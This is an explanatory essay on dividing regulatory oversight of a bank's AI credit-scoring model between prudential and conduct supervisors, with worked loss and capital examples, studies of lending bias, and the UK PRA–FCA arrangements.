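# Dividing oversight of an AI model that endangers both an institution and its customers

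## The two kinds of risk and three ways to divide oversight

A bank that lends to households has to estimate how likely each borrower is to fail to repay. Bankers call this estimate the probability of default, and some have used machine learning to help produce it for many years. Suppose a bank relies on a single model for these estimates, so that both its solvency and its customers' loan applications depend on it. The finance staff add up the model's estimates across all outstanding loans to forecast losses and work out how large a cushion the bank needs. Loan officers run each new application through the same model and use the result to approve or refuse the loan, and perhaps to set the interest rate.

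Errors in that software create two kinds of risk. Institutional risk is the danger to the bank itself: unexpected losses, too little capital, a breakdown in its operations. Customer-facing risk is the danger to the people about whom the bank makes decisions, such as an unfair refusal or an inflated price. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, sort the hazards of AI in banks and insurers along much the same line. Among the dangers to the firm they list a probability of default that is too low because someone fed the model inaccurate data. They also list several forms of model risk, the chance of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. One is a model that fits past data so closely that it fails in new conditions. Among the dangers to customers they list discriminatory decisions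 that stem from biased data, prices that exploit vulnerable people, and the exclusion of anyone who looks like a high risk. (They have a third category, for the financial system as a whole, which covers cases such as many banks using similar models and all pulling back at once.)

The two kinds of risk overlap. Crisanto and colleagues count bad publicity over unfair treatment of customers as a risk to the firm, so a harm to borrowers can also lead to losses for the bank. But the two harms don't always occur together, and they can differ in size. A bank can forecast its total losses well with a model that treats some applicants badly, and its accounts may then show no sign of a problem.

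### What supervisors do

Most countries have public authorities that oversee both risks. Prudential supervision aims to keep a financial institution solvent and operating. Conduct supervision covers how a firm treats its customers and behaves in markets.

Prudential and conduct supervision call for different approaches. The Group of Thirty's *The Structure of Financial Supervision* (2008), a comparison of 17 jurisdictions by a body of senior central bankers and financiers, describes prudential work as a mixture of rules and appraisal that relies more on persuasion than on fines. Conduct work centers on disclosure, suitable products and fair dealing, and conduct authorities tend to hire people with an enforcement background. The aims of the two can also conflict. In the Group of Thirty's example, a bank running short of cash may want to keep the problem private while it looks for a solution,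 but its investors want to know at once. A credit model can create a similar conflict if it turns away a whole group of borrowers, which may make the bank safer but may also be what a conduct supervisor wants to stop.

Whatever the aim, a supervisor's work comes down to setting rules, inspecting firms, demanding changes and punishing those that do not comply. Strictly speaking the first of these is regulation and the rest is supervision, though many authorities do both and the Group of Thirty uses the words interchangeably. The Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), the international standard for bank supervisors, has a detailed list of what the job requires. A supervisor should be able to:

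- set minimum standards, and raise them for an individual bank that looks risky;
- see the bank's board, staff and records, including records that an outside service provider holds;
- collect regular reports and check them, through on-site examinations or with outside experts;
- order corrections, restrict the bank's activities or suspend payments to its shareholders;
- fine the bank, replace or bar its managers and, at the limit, revoke its licence.

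For the credit model, that could mean reading the bank's own tests, ordering a repair and requiring extra capital until the repair is done.

The Basel Committee wrote this list for prudential supervisors and made safety and soundness their primary objective. A banking supervisor may have broader responsibilities, but these must be subordinate to that objective and may not conflict with it. So a country can make its banking supervisor responsible for protecting borrowers without giving that duty equal priority.

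### Three ways to divide the work

Functional allocation divides oversight by task, regardless of the type of firm. The task can be an activity or an objective. If tasks are activities, one authority oversees consumer lending and another oversees insurance, whether the lender is a bank or a phone company. A single lending authority would then be responsible for addressing both of the credit model's harms. If tasks are objectives, one authority keeps firms solvent and another makes sure they treat customers fairly, across all their activities. Two authorities would then examine the same model for different reasons.

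Entity-based allocation gives one authority oversight of all the activities of a firm or group. The authority that oversees a bank's credit model also oversees its deposits, trading desk and payment app, so it can see how trouble in one might spread to another.

Risk-based allocation assigns duties and supervisory effort by how likely and how serious the harm is. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to allocate resources in proportion to each bank's risk profile and its importance to the financial system. The EU's AI Act applies the idea to uses of AI, and its high-risk category includes credit underwriting. A risk level determines how much scrutiny a model gets but not who provides it, so a legislature that grades AI systems by risk still has to choose an authority by function or by entity.

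Financial economists have long debated the first two, which they usually call activity-based and entity-based regulation. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) distinguishes them by what the rule constrains. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house constrains a single activity. A minimum capital requirement constrains a combination of activities, because it ties the way a bank funds itself to the riskiness of everything it has lent. Rules on single activities suit cases where the activity can fail even though the firms performing it survive. If the activity would fail because the firm does, the rule has to apply to the firm. Borio and colleagues think much of finance falls into the second category, since heavy borrowing and the funding of long loans with short-term money both involve several activities. They also see merit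 in using both kinds of rule together.

Their distinction is between two kinds of rules, and one agency can enforce both. It still matters for how agencies divide the work, because an agency that sees only a bank's lending cannot judge whether the bank as a whole has enough capital.

Each method also has its own blind spot, which the IMF (2014) illustrated with a grid of activities against types of firm. An authority that covers only one type of firm, such as banks, loses sight of mortgage lending if that lending moves to another kind of company. If the authority instead covers only mortgage lending, it can oversee mortgages at any type of firm, but it will miss firms that move into an activity that nobody covers.

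### The usual classification

People who study financial supervision mostly use different labels. The Group of Thirty sorted national systems into four approaches, and the table lists these beside the allocations above. The examples describe the systems as they were in 2008.

| Approach | What determines the supervisor | Who handles prudential and conduct matters | Examples in 2008 | Nearest allocation |
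| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional | The firm's legal status (bank, broker, insurer) | The same authority, for each type of firm | China, Hong Kong, Mexico | Entity-based, one legal entity at a time |
| Functional | The type of business | The same authority, for each type of business | Brazil, France, Italy, Spain | Functional, by activity |
| Integrated | Nothing: one authority covers all financial firms | The same authority | Canada, Germany, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Entity-based, for whole groups |
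| Twin peaks | The objective | Two separate authorities | Australia, Netherlands | Functional, by objective |

The fit is loose in places. Only the second row is called "functional", although twin peaks is also functional in that it divides oversight by task. The Group of Thirty calls twin peaks "regulation by objective", and the attraction of twin peaks is that no single agency has to trade one aim off against the other. The institutional approach is only partly entity-based, because a group that owns both a bank and an insurer will have two supervisors. In Mexico in 2008, no authority supervised such groups as a whole or took the lead among the agencies that supervised their parts. Risk-based allocation has no row because authorities under any of the four approaches can set their priorities by risk.

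Real systems don't fit the table neatly, and the Group of Thirty doubted that a pure example of any approach exists. Some of the officials it interviewed used "institutional" and "functional" interchangeably to describe their own systems. The approaches mix partly because supervisors let their firms enter new lines of business. A banking supervisor that allows banks to sell investment products is supervising both a type of firm and a type of business. The United States did not fit any of the four approaches. The Group of Thirty called it functional with institutional elements and an added layer of state agencies.

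Some of the examples are also out of date. *Financial supervisory architecture* (2018), a later survey from the Bank for International Settlements, found that most jurisdictions made only incremental changes after the financial crisis. Those that changed their model mostly moved toward more integrated supervision and gave more of the work to central banks. The United Kingdom, the best-known integrated system in 2008, now appears as a twin peaks country in riskcompliance.biz's *Central banks and financial oversight*.

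The Group of Thirty did not find any of the four systems clearly superior at meeting all the aims of regulation. But it was judging whole systems, so its conclusion is little help in predicting which would catch a particular fault in a particular model.

### When an authority owns a failure

A failure mode is a specific way an AI system can go wrong and cause harm. For example, the credit model might underestimate defaults in a recession or score applicants from one neighborhood too harshly. An authority owns a failure mode only if it has the mandate, the powers and the information to act on it. The mandate is the legal responsibility for dealing with that kind of harm. Powers are the legal means to inspect and to compel a change. Information is what the authority needs to notice the failure and prove it. A failure mode is unowned if no authority has all three.

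The Basel Committee's standard includes the same elements, spread over several principles. It calls for responsibilities defined in law, powers of access and correction, and reports that the supervisor can verify. Where several authorities share bank supervision, it also calls for a public framework to prevent gaps between them.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold. For example, the European Central Bank (ECB) lacks the mandate to act when a bank treats borrowers unfairly. It directly supervises more than 100 large banks, but its *Frequently asked questions* place consumer protection outside its duties and leave it to national authorities. In a letter, the ECB (2017) traced this limit to the regulation that created its supervisory role. An ECB inspector who found an unfair credit model could presumably treat it as a threat to the bank, because it could lead to lawsuits or damage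 the bank's reputation, but not as a wrong to the borrowers.

The US National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, but it cannot examine the technology companies that increasingly supply them with AI, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, had already asked Congress in 2015 to consider granting the NCUA this authority. The NCUA still lacked it in September 2026, when FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill* (2026) described a proposal to grant it. That same month, Pape's *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline* (2026) reported an outage at one such vendor. Nine months before the outage, the NCUA had told a federal council that it might no longer need the authority to examine these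 vendors. The outage was caused by heat, not a faulty model, but the NCUA would also be unable to examine a vendor whose credit model went wrong.

In 2008, the US Federal Reserve began lending to investment banks it did not supervise. According to the Group of Thirty, it lacked the detailed knowledge of their finances that it needed to lend prudently. It got access to this information through an agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised the banks. Authorities often need an information gateway as well, which is a legal power that lets one authority pass confidential supervisory information to another. These gateways can be narrow. The Basel Committee's standard, for example, requires a bank supervisor that shares confidential information to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses it only for supervising banks or the banking system. It is not obvious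 whether an inquiry into discrimination against borrowers would qualify.

Two capable authorities can therefore leave a failure mode unowned. If the prudential supervisor holds the test results that reveal a credit model's bias, and the conduct supervisor holds the mandate and powers to correct it, neither can act until the prudential supervisor shares the results. An authority that owns a failure mode may also fail to act on it. The United Kingdom's integrated regulator was solely responsible for supervising Northern Rock, the bank that suffered a run in 2007. The regulator's own review found, among other lapses, that responsibility for the bank had passed between three heads of department in three years. The test identifies failures that no authority is able to act on, but not those that an authority could have acted on and didn't.

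The same kind of division arises outside finance. Crisanto and colleagues note that privacy, safety and fairness recur in general guidance on AI and may involve trade-offs. For example, a company might keep records of what people type into its AI system so that it can spot dangerous uses. A safety authority may want those records kept for years, while a privacy authority may want them deleted within weeks. If the privacy authority prevails and a harm comes to light after the records are deleted, the safety authority will have the mandate and powers to deal with it but no evidence.

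## How one credit model can harm both lender and borrower

Developers build a credit model from records of old loans. They take what a bank knew about past applicants, such as their income, debts and missed payments, and look for patterns that separate the people who repaid from the people who defaulted. The finished model turns a new applicant's details into a score, and each score corresponds to a chance of default. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the US supervisor of national banks, gives an example in which 60 borrowers with a score of 200 repay for every one who doesn't, which is a probability of default of about 1.6%.

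The bank refuses applicants whose scores fall below a cut-off. It also uses the model's estimates to help set prices and forecast losses, and can use them to calculate its minimum capital if its supervisor has approved the model. EU law requires banks that calculate capital this way to use the estimates in their lending decisions too. One wrong estimate can therefore distort approvals, prices, the loss forecast and the capital requirement.

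### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The loss forecast rests on a short formula:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount lent

If a $10,000 loan has a 5% probability of default and the bank loses 45% of the money when a borrower defaults, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.45 × $10,000, or $225. The bank loses either nothing or $4,500 on each loan, and $225 is the average over many such loans. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), banks treat this average as a cost of doing business. They cover it through the interest they charge and through provisions, which are sums they set aside for bad loans. If the true probability of default is 15%, the expected loss is $675, and a price based on 5% is $450 too low.

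Capital is for the years when losses exceed the average. The Basel formula estimates a stressed probability of default, meaning the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. It then sets the capital for each dollar lent:

capital = share lost on default × (stressed probability − ordinary probability)

The formula subtracts the ordinary probability because prices and provisions should already cover the losses it implies. The stressed probability is N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]. PD is the bank's own estimate of the probability of default, N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and R, which regulators prescribe, measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. With the Basel values of R for ordinary consumer loans, a 5% probability of default becomes about 17% under stress, and the bank needs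 capital worth 5.3% of the loan. A 15% probability becomes about 31%, and the bank needs 7.1%.

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* includes a cross-check that relies on the same estimate. Banks must compare their provisions with their total expected loss, and any shortfall reduces their capital. Since the bank calculates expected loss from its own probabilities of default, an estimate that is too low can make thin provisions look sufficient. If provisions exceed expected loss, however, supervisors must consider whether the estimate reflects market conditions before they let the bank count the excess as capital.

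### A worked example

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 applications for $10,000 loans, 7,000 from group A and 3,000 from group B. It approves 4,900 people in group A, or 70%, and 1,260 in group B, or 42%. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is 0.60. US lenders call this the adverse impact ratio and use it as a test for discrimination. The bank's credit model predicts that 5% of the approved borrowers in each group will default, or 308 people in total. The bank loses 45% of each loan that defaults, or $4,500, so it expects to lose $1,386,000.

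The prediction is right for group A, but group B defaults at 15%. That means 189 defaults in group B instead of the predicted 63, and 434 in all. The bank loses $1,953,000, which is 41% more than it forecast. It also holds only about $670,000 of capital against group B's loans, when a correct estimate would have required about $890,000.

A conduct supervisor can calculate the approval ratio as soon as the bank has made its decisions. A prudential supervisor has to wait for defaults, and the OCC warned that borrowers' creditworthiness may take 18 to 24 months to show. Even then, an overall default rate of about 7% instead of 5% could just reflect a weak economy. It could also arise, according to the OCC, because the weaker borrowers in a bank's target range accept its loan offers more often than it expected, so that losses exceed the forecast even though the model is accurate for every score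 band. To find the cause, someone has to split the defaults by group.

The model might also pass its routine tests. The OCC noted that developers often call a model valid as long as it ranks borrowers in the right order. But if the odds of repayment at a score of 200 fall from 60:1 to 30:1, and the odds at other scores also halve, the ranking stays the same while defaults roughly double. Similarly, the bank's model could rank the borrowers in group B perfectly and still predict only a third of their true default rate.

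### Two ways to repair the model

The OCC called moving the cut-off score the "easiest adjustment" for a bank that wants to bring losses back to target. The bank could raise its cut-off and approve 4,200 people in group A and 720 in group B. Or it could keep the number of approvals the same but collect better data on group B, such as rent payment records, so that it chooses borrowers who default at only 5%.

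| | Approved, A | Approved, B | Approval ratio | Defaults | Loss | Loss per $100 lent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 4,900 | 1,260 | 0.60 | 308 | $1,386,000 | $2.25 |
| Actual result | 4,900 | 1,260 | 0.60 | 434 | $1,953,000 | $3.17 |
| Stricter cut-off | 4,200 | 720 | 0.40 | 318 | $1,431,000 | $2.91 |
| Better data | 4,900 | 1,260 | 0.60 | 308 | $1,386,000 | $2.25 |

The stricter cut-off brings the loss to within about 3% of the forecast, which might satisfy a prudential supervisor who looks only at the total. Most of the improvement comes from lending less. The bank makes 1,240 fewer loans and avoids 116 defaults, so it turns away 1,124 people who would have repaid, 459 of them in group B. The approval ratio falls to 0.40, and a conduct supervisor would see a problem getting worse. (The table assumes that default rates among approved borrowers stay the same.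 In practice a stricter cut-off should lower them somewhat, unless the score has no power to tell good borrowers from bad near the cut-off.)

Better data solves the prudential problem. Losses match the forecast, and the estimate for group B is now correct, so the capital requirement is too. There are also 126 fewer defaults among the same number of borrowers, so the bank must have replaced at least 126 people who would have defaulted with people who repay and whom it used to refuse. The newly approved borrowers are better off, but a conduct supervisor who relied on the approval ratio would think nothing had changed for customers, because the ratio is still 0.60.

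A ratio of 0.60 also doesn't show whether the bank is treating group B unfairly, because group B may contain more people who would fail to repay. To judge fairness, a supervisor would need to know how many refused applicants would have repaid, but a bank doesn't normally find out what happens to people it turns away.

### Less information about some borrowers

A credit model can refuse good borrowers and approve bad ones in the same group if it has too little information to tell them apart. This happens with thin credit files, which contain few loans or only a short history. The best-known evidence is in *How Costly is Noise?*, for which Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit records of 50 million US consumers. Refused applicants have no mortgage repayment record, so they checked whether people who failed to get a mortgage later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

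One study found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. Using more advanced models or training a separate model for each group did little to close the gap. Differences in the credit files, including how sparse they were, explained roughly half of it.

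This gives a bank deciding between the two repairs a reason to choose better data. Using a simulation of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Their result suggests that the worked example is too pessimistic in holding approvals fixed, and that better information could raise the approval ratio as well as reduce losses. Without such a change, thin files tend to persist, because a person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one.

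Lenders might respond to the uncertainty by flagging the model's least certain predictions for separate handling. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that groups with incomplete credit histories could then make up a disproportionate share of the flagged cases, and asks whether that would itself be unlawful discrimination.

Accuracy can also differ between groups even when the average prediction is right for each of them. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, Boddupalli (2026) trained a model on 1.3 million loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. Predicted and actual default rates matched about equally well at every income level, but the model flagged 73% of the low-income borrowers who later defaulted and only 56% of the high-income ones. Some gap is normal when one group defaults more often, because more of that group will fall above any given risk threshold. Boddupalli's measure covers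 only people who defaulted, so it doesn't show how many reliable low-income borrowers the model wrongly flagged, which is what a conduct supervisor would most want to know.

### When the lender's loss is the borrower's gain

The worked example has a real counterpart. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. It compared profits instead of approval ratios, on the reasoning that a lender that prices risk correctly should earn similar returns from every group, with perhaps a little more from riskier ones. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

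The platform kept its risk score secret, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same data. It underestimated default among Black borrowers, much as the imaginary bank's model does for group B, and slightly overestimated it among women. As a result, Black borrowers got cheaper loans than their risk justified, at the lender's expense, while women paid too much and the lender profited. A prudential supervisor might eventually notice the underpriced loans in the loss figures, but would have little reason to look for the overpriced ones.

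Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors but raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson, because knowing a person's group can correct the average estimate for that group without making it much easier to tell its good borrowers from bad. But US law forbids lenders to use race or gender this way. The correction would also have reduced approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. So a more accurate model can widen the gaps that a conduct supervisor monitors.

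The audit covers one lender and relies on estimates of race and gender based on borrowers' names and, for race, where they lived. It tests only prices, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and priced the rest fairly would pass.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Accuracy and fairness don't always conflict, because developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but make different decisions about individuals. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) calculated how much fairer a lender could be by choosing among these models. Their method reverses the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, approval and refusal are equally likely to be right, so reversing the decision doesn't change accuracy on average. If the chance is 90%, reversing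 an approval reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.8. In a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the method could eliminate the approval gap between groups while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

A bank is unlikely to find such a favorable trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The calculation includes models that no ordinary training method could produce, and it uses group membership directly. It also treats a bad loan and a wrongly refused applicant as equal mistakes, and approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. A bank that loses $4,500 on a default and earns modest interest on a good loan will want a much higher chance of repayment. In the worked example, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 50 more wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants. If all 50 were loans that defaulted, they would cost $225,000, or 16%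 of the forecast loss. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also cites a warning that fairness improvements on the training data may not carry over to new applicants.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 people in and around the industry about how some US lenders search for fairer models. Most of those who described a search said they remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates and pick the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original. No regulator has said how much performance a lender should give up for fairness. Model risk staff want to give up very little, fair lending staff will accept a bit more, and the two have to "hash it out" before business executives decide. One interviewee complained that lenders may let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they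 retrain it, but refuse a similar loss to make it fairer.

This is the same disagreement as the one between prudential and conduct oversight, but inside a single firm, and it comes with a similar information problem. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build their models, so that nobody can accuse them of using it. At one firm, developers whose model failed a test for disparate impact (a concept whose legal status in US lending changed in 2026) were told only that they had to change the model. They weren't allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change.

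### When redress threatens capital

The expected loss formula covers borrowers who fail to repay, but not compensation that the bank may owe to customers, which can be much larger. Payment protection insurance (PPI) promised to cover a borrower's repayments after events such as illness or job loss, but British firms sold many policies to people who didn't need them or couldn't claim. Firms paid £38.3 billion to people who complained about PPI between January 2011 and December 2019, according to *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct supervisor. The FCA counted more than 32.4 million complaints. Lloyds alone paid £21.8 billion, according to BloombergQuint's *U.K. Banks Pay $66 Billion as Costliest Ever Scandal Winds Down*, and banks repeatedly took unexpected hits to their earnings.

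By 2013 prudential supervisors were treating such costs as a threat to capital. The Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) completes capital shortfall exercise with major UK banks* (2013) set out a recommendation that the PRA, the UK's prudential supervisor, deduct expected future losses and a realistic estimate of future redress from banks' stated capital. In the Bank of England's bank-by-bank figures, the deductions for eight large lenders came to £38.1 billion, out of about £218 billion of core capital. This total resembles the PPI bill only by coincidence, since it also includes loan losses and redress for other kinds of misconduct, which the figures don't separate. The deductions took £12.1 billion of Lloyds' £28.0 billion and £1.5 billion of the Co-operative Bank's £1.7 billion. After these and other adjustments, five of the eight were short of the PRA's standard by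 a total of £27.1 billion.

The PPI scandal came from sales practices rather than a faulty model, and nobody knows what redress for a biased credit model would cost. But a model applies the same fault to every applicant, so the cost could grow as it did with PPI. If the imaginary bank had to pay $800 to each of the 1,740 people it refused in group B, it would owe $1,392,000, slightly more than its entire forecast loss on loans.

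The PRA could not have worked out the redress costs from loan data. RTTNews' *UK regulator finds RBS Barclays Lloyds have capital shortfalls* reported that the analysis of future conduct costs came from the Financial Services Authority, which handled both conduct and prudential supervision until the PRA and the FCA replaced it in April 2013. Today a prudential supervisor would normally have to get that analysis from a different authority.

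## Dividing oversight by function

The idea of separating prudential from conduct supervision owes most to Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, who set it out in a 1995 pamphlet, *Twin Peaks*. Taylor later recalled that until then, people thought the structure of regulation made little practical difference. Britain had separate regulators for banking, securities and insurance. *Redrawing the regulatory map* (Taylor, 1997) proposed replacing them with two commissions, one for financial stability and one for consumer protection.

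Firms had expanded across the old boundaries. Banks were buying investment banks and forming links with insurers, and the resulting groups had so many regulators that none could easily see all of a group's risks. Taylor, in *Financial Services and Markets Act*, cited Barings, an old merchant bank that collapsed in 1995 because of problems in its securities arm.

That alone would favour a single regulator, but Taylor argues for two on the basis of what regulators are trying to achieve. A single authority can trade soundness against fair treatment in private. If the two aims belong to separate authorities, the conflict is more likely to become public, so that ministers or Parliament can settle it. The work also takes different skills, and an agency that employs both persuaders and enforcers may let one culture displace the other. Finally, an authority with one main aim is easier to hold to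 account.

The government elected in 1997 appeared to accept the point about blurred boundaries, but it created a single authority, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Taylor thought other motives mattered at least as much, including a scandal over personal pensions that salespeople had sold to people who were better off without them. The FSA's later record fits Taylor's warning about crowding out. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA counted 61 major topics that its board had discussed between January 2006 and July 2007, of which only one concerned the prudential risks of banks. The PRA and the FCA replaced the FSA in 2013.

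### The objections

The first two principles that Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) published for dividing up US financial regulators were to avoid overlapping responsibilities and to achieve complete coverage. These conflict for a credit model. If both authorities examine the whole model, the bank has to answer many questions twice, but if they divide it without overlap, some faults may be neither authority's responsibility.

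The boundary between prudential and conduct matters is also hard to draw. Unrepresentative training data makes a model inaccurate, which is a prudential matter, and can make it unfair, which is a conduct matter. Broadly worded laws add to the difficulty. In *Does Objectives-Based Financial Regulation Imply a Rethink of Legislatively Mandated Economic Regulation?*, Michael, Goo and Osaulenko describe legislation built around outcomes as a stark departure from traditional lawmaking, and note that it often relies on principles instead of detailed rules. Two authorities can apply the same principle to one model and reach different conclusions.

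Twin peaks assigns each of the two main aims of financial supervision to a separate authority, but a biased model can raise legal questions that fall under neither aim. In Britain, the courts and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforce the Equality Act 2010, which covers discrimination against borrowers, and the Information Commissioner handles misuse of applicants' personal data. The FCA can treat a discriminatory model as evidence that a bank is failing its customers, but it can't rule that the bank has broken equality law. The Commission can investigate, but it doesn't routinely inspect credit models.

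### One lending model and two British supervisors

Suppose the bank in the earlier worked example is British. Its model underestimates defaults in group B and refuses a larger share of that group's applicants. The PRA has approved the bank's own estimates for calculating capital.

That approval brings the bank under SS1/23, the PRA's supervisory statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. It has five principles. A bank should:

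- identify its models and classify them by risk;
- govern them properly, with a senior manager answerable for the framework;
- develop and use them soundly, on suitable data;
- have people independent of the developers validate them;
- limit the damage from models that underperform.

The principles apply to all kinds of models, including those a bank buys. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with chief risk officers from some of its largest firms how to apply them to AI. The topics included explainability, overfitting, independent validation and continuing monitoring, according to a letter from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

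The PRA could ask the bank how risky it considers the model, who validated it, whether the training data resembles today's applicants, and how predicted defaults compare with actual ones. Comparing defaults would reveal the problem with group B only if somebody split the results by group. British lenders often don't know their customers' ethnicity, so if group B is an ethnic minority, the bank may be unable to do this. If the PRA did find the error, it could require the bank to hold more capital or correct the model, or it could withdraw its approval for the bank to use the model in capital calculations.

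The FCA would start from the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty covers product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests the duty could push firms to be open about their use of AI and to make sure it doesn't discriminate against vulnerable customers or those with protected characteristics. In 2026 the FCA was asking firms how they test models, monitor outcomes, ensure fair treatment, and explain AI-driven decisions. For the imaginary bank, that could mean explaining the refusals in group B and showing that the approved borrowers got fair value. If the bank had breached the rules, the FCA could fine it or make it pay compensation.

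The FCA also has an interest in the bad loans. Its consumer credit rules require lenders to consider both the risk that the borrower won't repay and the risk that the borrower can't repay without hardship. Many of the group B borrowers who unexpectedly defaulted may have taken on debt they couldn't afford.

The table applies the two mandates to faults of the kind described in the previous section.

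| Fault | PRA's interest | FCA's interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model underestimates default in one group | Strong: losses rise and capital is too low | Strong, if borrowers can't afford the loans |
| Model overestimates one group's risk, so its members pay too much | Weak: the bank profits | Strong: price and value |
| Model refuses reliable people with thin credit files | Weak: the bank loses some business | Some, but the Consumer Duty doesn't entitle anyone to a loan |
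| Bank can't explain a model it bought | Strong: validation | Strong: explaining decisions and monitoring outcomes |

The third fault comes closest to falling outside both regulators' oversight. The FCA has powers over the bank and probably a mandate to act, since excluding reliable borrowers could be a poor outcome. But without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, the FCA would struggle to show that the model had made a mistake. Better cooperation with the PRA wouldn't help, because the PRA doesn't have this information either.

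For the other faults, information is less of an obstacle. Both authorities can demand documents from the bank, and British law lets each pass confidential information to the other to help the other do its job. But a PRA official still has to recognize that a validation report contains something the FCA would want.

### Which manager answers for the model

Both authorities can also act against individuals. Under the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each top manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, either authority can penalize the manager, provided it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

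The regime does not prescribe a senior manager for AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. SS1/23 makes someone answerable for model risk, probably the chief risk officer at many banks. The head of retail lending may answer for how the bank treats borrowers. If the model refuses too many people in group B, the risk officer can say that it passed validation, and the head of lending can say that the risk department approved it. The regime should prevent this, but only if the two managers' statements of responsibilities make clear who decides whether the model is fit to use on customers.

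A technology failure at TSB, a British bank, shows how the regime can work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The FCA and the PRA investigated together, and in 2022 the FCA fined the bank £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank got enough assurance from its main supplier about the supplier's readiness. No AI was involved, but a bank that relies on a vendor's word that a credit model works would make a similar mistake.

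Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in May 2026, that would change the regime by repealing detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and allowing firms to notify the FCA of some appointments instead of seeking approval first. The authorities could keep much of the detail in their own rules. If they don't, it may become harder to work out who was responsible for a model.

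### When the two authorities disagree

The most likely dispute over the imaginary bank concerns the stricter cut-off, which would reduce its losses but widen the gap in approvals.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2012, requires the authorities to coordinate. Each must consult the other, but need not get its agreement, before doing something that may materially harm the other's objectives. Where appropriate, each must also get information and advice from the other on matters of common interest. A memorandum between them sets out the practical arrangements. The duty to coordinate applies only so far as it is compatible with each authority's objectives and not disproportionately burdensome.

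The PRA has one way to overrule the FCA. Under section 3I of the Act, it can direct the FCA not to use a power against a bank, or not to use it in a particular way. To do so, the PRA must believe that the FCA's action may threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or may cause a firm to fail in a way that would harm that stability, and that the direction is necessary to prevent this. The FCA has no equivalent power over the PRA.

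These conditions are much narrower than a general right to put soundness first. If the FCA told the imaginary bank to compensate the people it wrongly refused, the bill might match a year's expected loan losses. That would hurt the bank but not threaten the financial system, so the PRA would have no grounds to intervene. It could only make sure the bank had enough capital to pay, as it did in 2013 when banks faced far larger bills for payment protection insurance.

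In an ordinary dispute neither authority prevails, so the bank has to satisfy both. Here that points toward collecting better data on group B, which is slower and more expensive than a stricter cut-off but meets both authorities' demands. If the bank were large enough for the PRA to use section 3I, customers might have to wait. The FCA would keep its mandate and its evidence but lose the power to act, and no regulator would be dealing with the harm to borrowers while the direction lasted.

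### How the two have handled AI

In October 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA published a joint discussion paper on how their rules applied to AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) summarized the 54 responses. Respondents found the regulatory landscape complex and fragmented, especially the rules on data, and asked for closer alignment on fairness, bias and protected characteristics. They also complained that suppliers don't always give firms enough information to oversee AI products. They generally thought that SS1/23 and the senior managers regime were adequate for AI, although SS1/23 needed some clarification. Few wanted new rules, which is unsurprising because industry bodies and banks made up over 40% of the respondents. The summary contained no policy proposals.

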